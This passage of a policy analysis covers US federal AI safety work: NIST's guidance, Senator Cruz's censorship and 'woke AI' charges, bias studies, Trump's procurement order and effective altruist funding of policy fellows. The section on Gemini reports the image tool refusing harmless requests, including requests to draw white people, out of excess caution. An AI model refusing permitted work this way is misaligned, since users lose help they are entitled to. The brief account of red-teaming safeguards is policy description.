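Cruz had quoted NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), which Biden's AI order required. In it, NIST described twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, then suggested actions over about 35 pages. The table shows how the institute handled seven of those risks in its own guidance on misuse.

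| Risk in NIST's profile | Place in the institute's misuse guidance |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Central, with an appendix on chemical and biological misuse |
| Information security, including hacking | Central, with an appendix on cyberattacks |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Covers child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people made without consent |
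| Harmful bias or homogenization | Not a named misuse risk, but a glossary entry mentions "discriminatory outputs" |
| Information integrity | Not a named misuse risk |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Hateful content is not a named misuse risk |
| Confabulation (confident false answers) | Outside the scope, which is deliberate misuse |

The other five risks in the profile are privacy, environmental impact, intellectual property, unhealthy reliance on AI, and faulty or improperly obtained components.

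Cruz had quoted the profile accurately, and several of its categories do concern speech. NIST's hateful content category included "denigrating or stereotypical content". Its information integrity category covered output that fails to separate fact from opinion or that could be used in disinformation campaigns. One example was a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely and briefly pushed down the stock market.

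Ideas from the earlier fights over disinformation policy also entered AI guidance. NIST took its definition of information integrity from a research roadmap that the Biden White House published in 2022, and it acknowledged the source in a footnote. Cruz's staff cite the same roadmap as evidence that the administration was treating misinformation as a national security threat.

NIST's definition of trustworthy information is less alarming than its origins. Under that definition, such information distinguishes fact from opinion and "acknowledges uncertainties". A chatbot that flatly called the laboratory theory false in 2020 would have failed that test. On bias, NIST conceded that people disagree about when a difference between groups counts as a harm. The framework was voluntary, and organisations could adapt how they measured the risks. These qualifications would protect open debate if developers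 followed them closely, but a cautious company might see the word "disinformation" and train its model to avoid the subject.

The profile's listed contact was NIST's AI Innovation Lab, not the institute. But the two efforts shared people, including Elham Tabassi, the institute's chief technology officer, who contributed to the profile. Critics who treated the profile as the institute's work were conflating two separate but closely connected offices.

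### The institute's guidance and tests

The institute set out its own priorities in a different document, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1; U.S. AI Safety Institute, 2025). NIST (2025) released the second draft on 15 January, five days before Trump returned to office, and invited comments until March. The draft is about people who deliberately use a model to endanger public safety or national security. Its examples are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

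The method starts before training, when the developer writes a "threat profile" describing who might misuse the model, what steps the attack would take, and where the model could help. The developer then estimates the marginal risk, meaning the danger the model adds to what an attacker could already do with a search engine or another tool. Next, the developer tests the model's abilities, has a "red team" try to get past its safeguards, and decides whether to release it. Counting only marginal risk discourages broad suppression of information, because a model adds little danger by repeating what is already in any library.

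The tests the institute suggested also have little to do with opinions, such as whether a joke is hateful. In one, a model tries to break into a remote server. In another, novices use a model to fix problems with a laboratory procedure, and researchers measure whether the procedure works. DualChem, the institute's later chemistry test with Scale AI, is similar, because an expert can check whether a chemical recipe would work.

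Even the draft's provisions on images are hard to call partisan. In 2024 Cruz himself was promoting the Take It Down Act, which he had written with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and called "a tailored solution to a real problem". The bill would legally require platforms to remove intimate images, including AI fakes, after a victim complained, whereas the institute was offering advice.

Critics can still object to parts of AI 800-1. The institute introduced its examples of harmful content with "such as", so a later official could add to them. It suggested that developers filter training data, train models to refuse requests, monitor use and restrict users who try to misuse a model. These techniques would all work equally well against unpopular opinions. The institute also referred developers to NIST's generative AI profile for risks outside the document's scope, so the guidance still covered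 information integrity and bias by reference. But it also recommended that companies publish details of their safeguards and their criteria for filtering data, which would let outsiders see at least some of what a company had chosen to block.

### Cruz's case against NIST

In the 2025 report, Cruz's staff argued that all this had gone beyond advice. They wrote that the institute had set up a testing programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to look for offensive content and "speech harms" among other risks. They also said the administration "required" companies that had signed Biden's voluntary AI pledge to take part. If so, NIST's list of risks would have become a mandatory test for those companies.

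The staff's evidence for that requirement is weak. One document they cite is NIST's announcement of its voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A company might have felt unable to refuse, but showing this would require evidence of what officials said to it, which Jordan was asking for.

Critics who called AI safety censorship had a stronger case about red-teaming. In computer security, the term usually covers only technical weaknesses. Biden's executive order extended it to "harmful or discriminatory outputs", and the institute copied that phrase into the glossary of its draft AI 800-1. In the draft's guidance for developers, however, red teams only test whether an attacker could get past the safeguards against misuse.

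The staff concluded that the administration had "begun to establish a censorship apparatus for AI". Elsewhere they wrote, more cautiously, that "it may have been only a matter of time" before officials censored AI through programmes that Congress had created. The cautious version is closer to their evidence. The profile shows that NIST was prepared to treat some kinds of speech as risks, and CISA's history makes it reasonable to worry about where that could lead. But the staff did not identify any opinion that the institute had asked a company to suppress.

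By the time the report appeared, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department houses the institute, had also raised the censorship charge when he announced the institute's new name in June 2025. Cruz's staff recommended guardrails to stop the institute from "curtailing speech" and more openness about what agencies say to companies on matters affecting speech, but they did not ask Congress to close the institute. In October Cruz announced a bill against government pressure on private companies and said that no official should apply such pressure "regardless of party", according to Bloomberg Law's *Cruz Bill Takes Aim at Alleged Biden Censorship of Social Media* (2025). Such rules would address much of the critics' argument while leaving the institute free to test whether a model can help someone make nerve gas.

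## Bias, fairness and the charge of "woke AI"

Unlike the censorship charge, which is about what developers stop AI systems from producing, the charge of "woke AI" is about adjustments that critics believe tilt a system towards left-wing answers or favoured groups. Many of those adjustments come from the study of discrimination by algorithms, a technical field older than chatbots.

### Discrimination by algorithms

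Software can treat groups unequally even if it has no data on anyone's race or sex. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers had trained it to predict medical costs, assuming that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that fixing this would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. It is hard to call that fix political, because the program was meant to find the patients who needed extra care and was missing many of them.

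Other cases involve a choice between values. Suppose 80 of every 100 loan applicants in group A would repay, and 60 of every 100 in group B. A perfect model approves 80% of A and 60% of B. A bank that wants to approve 70% of each has to turn away ten good borrowers in A and lend to ten people in B who will default. Supporters of intervention say that the gap may itself come from past discrimination, and that real models are far from perfect and often make more mistakes about one group. Critics object that the bank is now judging people by their group.

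American civil rights law contains both ideas. It forbids treating a person worse because of race, and in some areas, such as hiring, it also restricts practices with an unjustified unequal effect, which lawyers call "disparate impact". In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give up disparate-impact enforcement as far as the law allowed.

The Biden White House backed both ideas in its nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which its science office published in October 2022. Four of its five principles, on safety, privacy, explanation and access to a human decision-maker, said little about group identity. The other began, "You should not face discrimination by algorithms", and covered unjustified "impacts" as well as unjustified treatment. The science office advised developers to carry out "proactive equity assessments", use representative data, and test for disparities before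 and after release.

Early Republican objections did not extend to NIST. In January 2023 two House committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, complained that issuing the Blueprint alongside the risk framework Congress had asked NIST to write sent conflicting messages.

Biden's AI order of October 2023 went further, with a section on "Advancing Equity and Civil Rights". In it, Biden asked the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing, and the Labor Department to advise federal contractors on discrimination in hiring. In March 2024 the budget office issued a memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on AI that affects "the rights and safety of the public". Agencies using AI in decisions about people's rights had to check it for discrimination and, with some exceptions, stop using it if they could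 not meet the memo's standards.

None of these equity tasks appears in NIST's *AI Congressional Mandates, Executive Orders and Actions*, the agency's list of its duties. NIST's duty to work on bias came from Congress, which told it in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 to support standards for finding bias in AI training data and applications. Trump vetoed the defence bill that contained the act, but for other reasons, and Congress overrode him. In December 2020 he also signed an order on the government's own use of AI. CDT (2025), a digital rights group, points out that he told agencies to give priority to civil rights and civil liberties.

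Testing for bias had support in both parties before Biden took office. Under Biden, the White House began describing the work in terms of "equity", which many conservatives understood to mean equal results for groups rather than equal treatment of individuals. The Blueprint addressed unequal impacts, which gave them some grounds for that reading. Cruz later proposed an amendment against equity rules for AI. But the argument remained fairly abstract until critics could cite pictures made by Google's AI as examples.

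### Gemini's images

In February 2024 users of Gemini, Google's chatbot, found that its new image generator was producing historically inaccurate pictures of people. A request for a German soldier in 1943 produced Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other users got Black Vikings, a female pope and Founding Fathers of several races. Some found that Gemini refused to draw white people but would draw people of other races. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

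Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the fault the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better.* (2024). Image models learn from pictures that contain plenty of stereotypes, so a request for "a doctor" may return only images of white men. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but Raghavan wrote that the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and was treating harmless requests as sensitive. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the results "completely unacceptable".

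Critics were right about much of this. Google deliberately adjusted its product to increase diversity, and the adjustment overrode accuracy, though according to Raghavan the resulting historical errors were unintended. The company also released the product without catching failures that ordinary users found within weeks.

The episode is much weaker evidence against the government. Google had published a principle on avoiding unfair bias in 2018, under Trump. The institute had named its director only two weeks before the pause, and its first testing agreements, that August, were with other companies. A critic could best link the government to the episode through the voluntary pledge that Google and other developers made at the White House in July 2023, which included research on avoiding harmful bias. The pledge shows that officials encouraged this kind of work, but not that anyone asked Google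 to produce diverse images of Vikings.

Politicians were still bringing up the episode long after Google withdrew the feature. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance recalled AI systems that tried to tell people George Washington was Black. He promised that American AI would be free of "ideological bias".

### Measuring political lean

Researchers have tried to measure whether AI systems lean left in general, at first by giving chatbots political tests designed for people. Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models and found that most models scored left of centre on most tests.

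The method has a serious weakness. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular quiz of 62 statements. Researchers usually force the model to pick an answer such as "agree" or "strongly disagree". When models could answer freely, their answers were substantially different, and even small changes to the wording of the prompt could alter them. People seldom ask a chatbot to fill in a questionnaire, so its score may reveal little about the help it gives them.

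For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans read answers from 24 models to 30 political questions and judge which way each answer leaned. On 18 of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left. Democrats saw this too, though less strongly than Republicans. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant and Google's the smallest, a year after the Gemini controversy. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers found the answers less slanted.

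That is the critics' best evidence, since it uses realistic answers and does not rely on conservatives' opinions alone. But an answer can seem slanted without being wrong. If the evidence on a question favours one party's position, many readers will see an accurate answer as slanted and a compromise between the two parties' positions as fair.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic tested whether models give both political sides equal help, using 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay in favour of the Democratic position on health care, and the other for an essay in favour of the Republican one. Another model then judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. Gemini 2.5 Pro treated the two sides alike in 97% of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, OpenAI's GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic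 was grading its competitors with one of its own models as the main judge, so the small differences near the top don't mean much. Companies have since replaced most of these models. A model could also pass this test and still lean to one side whenever a user asks a plain question.

Together these studies make it likely that most chat models of 2024 and 2025 leaned somewhat left when they answered political questions. They do not show that developers intended this. Rozado found that base models, which have learned from text but have not yet been trained as assistants, scored close to the centre. This could mean that the lean comes from later training, or only that base models often answered incoherently, since incoherent answers also average out near the centre.

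The bias may also come from the training text. In a letter to the foundation that runs Wikipedia (*Chairman Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Left-Wing Ideological Bias on Wikipedia*, on the Senate Commerce Committee's website), Cruz argued that the encyclopedia favours left-wing news sources and that every major language model has been trained on it. If he is right, some of the models' lean comes from their training text and not from a deliberate choice by developers.

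Training a model to be truthful may make it less politically neutral. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), Fulay, Brannon and colleagues used everyday and scientific facts to train scoring models to prefer true statements to false ones. The models tended to prefer left-leaning political statements, especially on climate, energy and labour unions. The researchers could not say whether this came from the facts, hidden patterns in the data or what the models had learned earlier.

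### The order against "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it he called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". He gave three examples without naming any company. One model, plainly Gemini, had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings.

Trump's definition of DEI in AI combined the "suppression or distortion of factual information about race or sex", which almost nobody would defend, with the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A chatbot has to use those concepts to explain them, and scholars disagree about how well the evidence supports them.

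The order allows agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

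The truth-seeking principle in Trump's order is close to the definition of trustworthy information in NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI, which Cruz had attacked. Both call for acknowledging uncertainty.

The neutrality principle is less strict than it sounds. Trump told the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing a model's system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives it), specifications or evaluations. A company with a slanted product could therefore satisfy much of the rule by being open about the slant. But a vendor that broke the contract and failed to fix the problem would have to pay for the system's removal.

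The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued its guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), on 11 December 2025, three weeks late. OMB restated the neutrality principle but left out the order's phrase "such as DEI". It told agencies to ask a vendor for at least an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles.

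That list does not include results of tests for political bias, but an agency may ask for them if it thinks its planned use calls for more scrutiny, and it may also ask what the developer's safety filters block. OMB gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their buying procedures and exempted national security systems. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise. Agencies have to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable".

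Hickok (2026) argued in Lawfare that the guidance is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves and hardly touches existing contracts. That is a fair complaint if the problem is as serious as Trump described, but someone who worries about government control of speech may find the weakness reassuring.

The guidance also doesn't cover the institute's main work, because OMB excluded standards and tests that agencies develop for general use, such as methods for evaluating or red-teaming AI. The Trump administration also continued to call for civil rights protections in the government's own use of AI. In an April 2025 memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (in AGORA's copy), OMB promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy".

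### Neutrality as political control

Critics of the order make nearly the same argument that Cruz made about NIST. They object that the order leaves someone who works for the president to decide which ideas count as "ideological dogmas". Brookings, a Washington think tank, asked what a ban on DEI would mean in practice, since it surely could not require algorithms to favour discrimination. A vendor that is unsure what the order forbids may, to be safe, train its model to avoid the history of segregation altogether.

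The administration answers that the rules bind only what the government buys. Trump wrote in the order that Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" how AI models sold to private customers work. This answer has merit, because any customer may specify what it wants, and a department has good reason to refuse an AI research assistant that invents Black Founding Fathers. The Supreme Court has also long given the government more freedom when it spends money than when it regulates. But in 2013 the Court ruled that the government could not make groups adopt an official opinion as their own in return for AIDS funding.

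How much that limit matters depends on how companies respond. A developer could give federal customers a separate system prompt and leave the chatbot unchanged for everyone else. But training a separate model is expensive, so a company might instead change the model the public also uses. Cruz's supporters argued that voluntary standards could have a similar effect because a large customer's preferences can spread through a whole market, so it is hard for them to dismiss this worry.

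Trump's remarks also went beyond procurement. According to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), he said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and urged all American companies to "join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology". Presidents are allowed to try to persuade companies, and he attached no threat. Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, came closer to a threat that same month. He demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because, he said, their chatbots had ranked Trump unfavourably on antisemitism, and he suggested the companies might have broken consumer protection law. Missouri was still suing the federal government at the time for pressuring platforms over speech.

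The written rules are fairly mild and mostly require disclosure. The larger danger is selective enforcement, because "woke" is an easy word to use against a supplier that has annoyed the White House for other reasons. Officials later used the word against Anthropic.

### The instruction to NIST

On the day Trump signed the order, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan, titled *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in AGORA's copy, recommended that NIST remove every mention of misinformation, DEI and climate change from its risk framework, but set no deadline. *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing, says the plan "encourages" NIST to make the change.

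References to diversity are easy to find in the framework. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends giving priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" in managing AI risks and having a demographically diverse team inform decisions. Both recommendations concern the people who manage the risks rather than what a chatbot writes. NIST also recommended assessing the environmental impact of training and running models, a wider subject than climate change. Misinformation comes up mainly in the separate 2024 profile on generative AI, so editing only the framework would leave in place most of what Cruz had objected to.

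NIST can delete those lines and continue its work on bias. The framework separately recommends that organisations evaluate "fairness and bias", and the 2020 act still requires the agency to support standards for such tests. Deleting that recommendation too would be a much bigger change, because it helps hospitals notice faulty programs like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

NIST had not finished the revision by late August 2026, thirteen months after the instruction. In a note above the original text of the web edition of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), it cited the Action Plan's request and stated that a revised version was "in progress". Meanwhile, NIST kept building on the framework. In April 2026 it released a concept note for a companion document on critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

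The instruction creates a problem for NIST, whose influence depends on looking neutral. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), NIST promised to review the framework by 2028 with formal input from the AI community. The White House instead told it in advance which subjects to remove. A critic who thought the 2023 text reflected Democratic priorities could see this as a correction, but companies abroad and future administrations may see a technical standard that changes with the presidency. NIST had already made similar changes in 2025 to the agreement for the institute's research partners.

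## Effective altruist money, fellows and research partners

Ted Cruz attacked what NIST had written and also asked who had paid the people behind it. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to effective altruism, was often involved. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The institute was a federal office with a federal budget, but some organisations that influenced its duties or hoped to work with it had taken the couple's money.

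### The funding network

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a major funder of public health, animal welfare and AI safety. It has given away about $7 billion, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Its work in Washington became a public issue in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described its reach across Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Biden signed his AI order about two weeks later.

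Much of the article was about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that places people with technical knowledge in government offices and think tanks for up to two years. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen of Horizon's AI fellows. Some worked for senators who were drafting AI legislation, including Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and others worked in the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. Open Philanthropy also supported RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security.

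The sums below come from Politico and, for Horizon, from the Washington Examiner's November 2025 investigation *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

| Organisation | Reported funding | Part in federal AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to start; $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the couple's foundation | Supplies fellows to Congress, agencies and think tanks |
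| CSET | $55 million before its 2019 launch; $42 million in 2021 | Two of its senior staff joined Biden's White House |
| RAND | $5.5 million for AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, both in spring 2023 | Helped draft Biden's AI order |

Jason Matheny had a role in all three. He was CSET's founding director, worked in Biden's White House in 2021 and 2022, and then became RAND's chief executive. He also sat on Horizon's advisory board. In September 2023 he became a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the AI company Anthropic.

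In October 2023 Matheny told a RAND meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" a "key executive action" expected from the White House the following week. A RAND spokesperson later said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz thought this understated RAND's role. In a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released, he cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, especially for section 4 of Biden's order. He added that the order contained all six recommendations that RAND scientist Jeff Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023.

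That overlap does not show who persuaded whom, because Alstott had recently worked in the same White House and its staff may already have agreed with him. RAND's drafting still matters to the institute's history because Section 4 of the order gave NIST its AI safety tasks, and Commerce founded the institute to carry them out.

### How the network acquired a party label

Most of the critics Politico quoted in 2023 were academics and watchdogs who worried about the power of technology billionaires. They did not describe the network as Democratic. Republicans could later describe it that way because of its two most famous donors.

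Moskovitz pledged $20 million in 2016 to help defeat Trump. *The $43 Billion Machine*, a report by the Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, puts the political donations of Moskovitz and his organisation at $135 million, all of it to Democrats. By September 2026, conservative media were introducing him by reference to his donations. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, called him a "Dem megadonor" and said critics accused his network of running a campaign of AI "doomerism".

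Sam Bankman-Fried damaged the movement's reputation even more. He was its best-known follower and ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. He was one of the largest Democratic donors in that year's midterms, though he later said he had given about as much to Republicans through channels that hid his name. A jury convicted him of fraud on 2 November 2023, the day after Kamala Harris announced the institute.

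Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz had bankrolled. Bankman-Fried's giving stopped a year before the institute existed, so it is a poor explanation for anything the institute did. Moskovitz matters much more, because his money was still paying for fellows and research while the institute was being set up. His political donations show which party he wanted to win, but we can't tell from them what the people he funded wanted from AI policy.

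Horizon places fellows in both parties' offices, regardless of which party he prefers. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and the conservative Heritage Foundation had also taken fellows.

### Conflicts of interest

Critics of the network complained that its members had a financial interest in the rules they worked on, that their research was weak, and that they shared an ideology. These complaints are easy to confuse, but each needs different evidence. The first people to make the financial complaint were not opponents of Biden.

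Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that only looked independent.

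The network had links to companies that AI rules would affect. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

Critics feared these companies would benefit if developers needed a government license to build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said only some companies could cope with such a requirement and that it would entrench them. In April 2023 Alstott sent a licensing plan to members of another funder's network, saying he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said the plan was unfinished and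 that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, denied that money was the motive. He said the OpenAI grant had paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He argued that rules for frontier models would burden companies with vast resources and spare smaller ones. He also said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing Horizon's fellows.

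Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. But in an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also welcomed ideological diversity and required no particular worldview, so the document is evidence of a preference for applicants interested in those risks more than of a test of their beliefs.

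Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy. In 2025 he moved his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. This makes it hard to argue that he was trying to enrich himself, but a charity that owns part of an AI company still has more to give away when the company does well. TNW made the broader point in September 2026 that AI safety funding originates with "the same handful of companies", whether it comes from founders, employees or corporate budgets. Officials and the public should know about these financial interests even if nobody acts on them.

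Levine's argument about licensing was less convincing. A large company can afford a licence more easily than a new company can, and the new company would also need one to compete at the frontier. But Biden's order created no licences, and its reporting requirement protected established companies from competitors much less than critics had feared.

### Cruz's inquiry into borrowed staff

In mid-2024 Cruz took up the financial complaint and directed it at the Biden administration. He wrote to the Commerce and Transportation departments, the Federal Trade Commission and the National Science Foundation about the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). This 1970 law lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, and the lender often keeps paying them.

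The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* gives Cruz's reasons for investigating. Biden's order had given agencies more than 100 tasks, and in April 2024 the White House said they had completed everything required of them. They had hired only 150 people into AI roles, so Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done much of the work. He cited a report that Moskovitz was paying for fellows at the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, and concluded that large AI companies were influencing policy "from the inside".

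The hiring figures are weak evidence for this, because agencies such as NIST already employed people who could do the work. Cruz also blurred the difference between a donor and a company. Moskovitz had helped found Facebook, but by then he ran a business software firm, Asana, and the fellows' money came from philanthropy. A fellow placed at Commerce also did not necessarily work at the institute. The Examiner later described one at the department's Bureau of Industry and Security who researched export controls.

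Cruz did identify a gap in oversight. Agencies did not have to report IPA loans to the government's central personnel office, so Congress had no easy way to learn how many people were being paid by outside groups, or where they worked. A public register would have addressed much of both his complaint and Skaggs's.

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner obtained documents about one such loan. Its article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Matheny had used the IPA to bring Ben Buchanan from CSET into the White House. Buchanan later helped design Biden's limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic at about the time Buchanan joined the government, and the company later urged Trump to keep controls on chip exports.

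The payment records weaken the case for a conflict of interest. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary while he worked at the White House, but the federal government reimbursed it every month. A fellow whose salary a nonprofit pays without reimbursement is different, because the donor is giving an agency labour that it would otherwise have to buy.

Buchanan told the Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had also used the IPA to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that Buchanan's ties to CSET did not mean its donors had dictated his views, because donors often support people who already agree with them.

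Chip controls also had many supporters outside the EA movement, including Republicans who wanted to slow China's military progress. Senator Jim Banks of Indiana introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow too, and his office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. This kind of influence is hard to measure, because the fellow may have changed Banks's mind, or Banks may have wanted a specialist because he already cared about the subject.

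### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six weeks after the institute was announced, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee made the complaint about research quality in a letter to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. The signers included Frank Lucas, the committee's Republican chairman; Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat; and Jay Obernolte, who later co-led the House AI task force.

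The Science Committee members were worried about how the institute would choose the outside researchers it planned to fund. NIST had not announced a competition for the grants, and the members wanted it to award the money openly and on scientific merit. They wrote that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by answering expert critics. Researchers in the field also disagreed about its scope and basic definitions. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research Funding* (2023) quotes their warning that good tests for language models could take years to develop, and that NIST should not rush the work "at the expense of doing it right".

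According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, House members wanted to avoid paying for tests that did not measure what they were said to measure, or for research that companies kept secret. They asked NIST to brief their staff on how it would award grants and use the money.

The letter never mentions effective altruism. Politico made that connection when it reported that the complaint about transparency centred on a possible grant to RAND. VentureBeat repeated the report, including its description of RAND as a think tank "tied to tech billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism". RAND had helped write the order that created the work it might now be paid to do, which made the lack of competition look worse. But the members' objection would have applied equally to a grant to a university with no ties to the movement. People who learned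 of the letter through the coverage of RAND could easily mistake a complaint about grant procedure for one about effective altruism.

Their scientific criticism was fair. In 2023 AI safety researchers published many of their findings without formal peer review, often for readers who shared their assumptions, and they had few agreed ways to test a model for dangerous abilities. These weaknesses were a reason for NIST to be careful about whom it funded, and also a reason to involve a measurement agency.

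A later request by three signers of the December letter supports that reading. In February 2024, Obernolte, Lofgren and the Democrat Haley Stevens asked for another $10 million to set up the institute. Two more Republicans, James Baird and Tom Kean, joined them, according to *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, 2024).

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, criticized the research more harshly. He called the movement's focus on AI catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely such events were and how anyone could know. Those questions are a good challenge to someone who estimates the chance of human extinction, but a weaker one to a chemistry test like DualChem, whose answers experts can check.

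### Ideology and foreign influence

Venkatasubramanian had helped write Biden's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, so he was an awkward ally for Republicans who considered the network left-wing. He and Raji objected that Open Philanthropy's money diverted attention from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Raji said the people it funded were "so homogenous in their ideology" that they could outmanoeuvre everyone else.

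Cruz associated the same network with the subjects that Raji thought it neglected. In his letters about borrowed staff, he called "algorithmic discrimination" an alarmist phrase meant to justify policing AI, and in his letter to RAND he wrote of NIST's "woke AI 'safety' standards". If Raji was right, Open Philanthropy was steering Washington away from the work that Cruz most disliked.

RAND is the one case where Cruz's version has some support. The Department of Homeland Security paid RAND in 2021 and 2022 for research on false and misleading information, and in April 2024 RAND published a paper suggesting that the government could set basic content moderation requirements for AI. Cruz was entitled to ask how this work related to RAND's advice on the executive order. But the government funded the Homeland Security research, so that research is weak evidence of what Moskovitz or other effective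 altruists wanted.

On 21 November 2024, soon after Trump's election victory, Cruz asked the Justice Department whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British nonprofit, had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organisation or other "foreign principal" to register and disclose that work. GovAI began at Oxford University and has received grants from Open Philanthropy.

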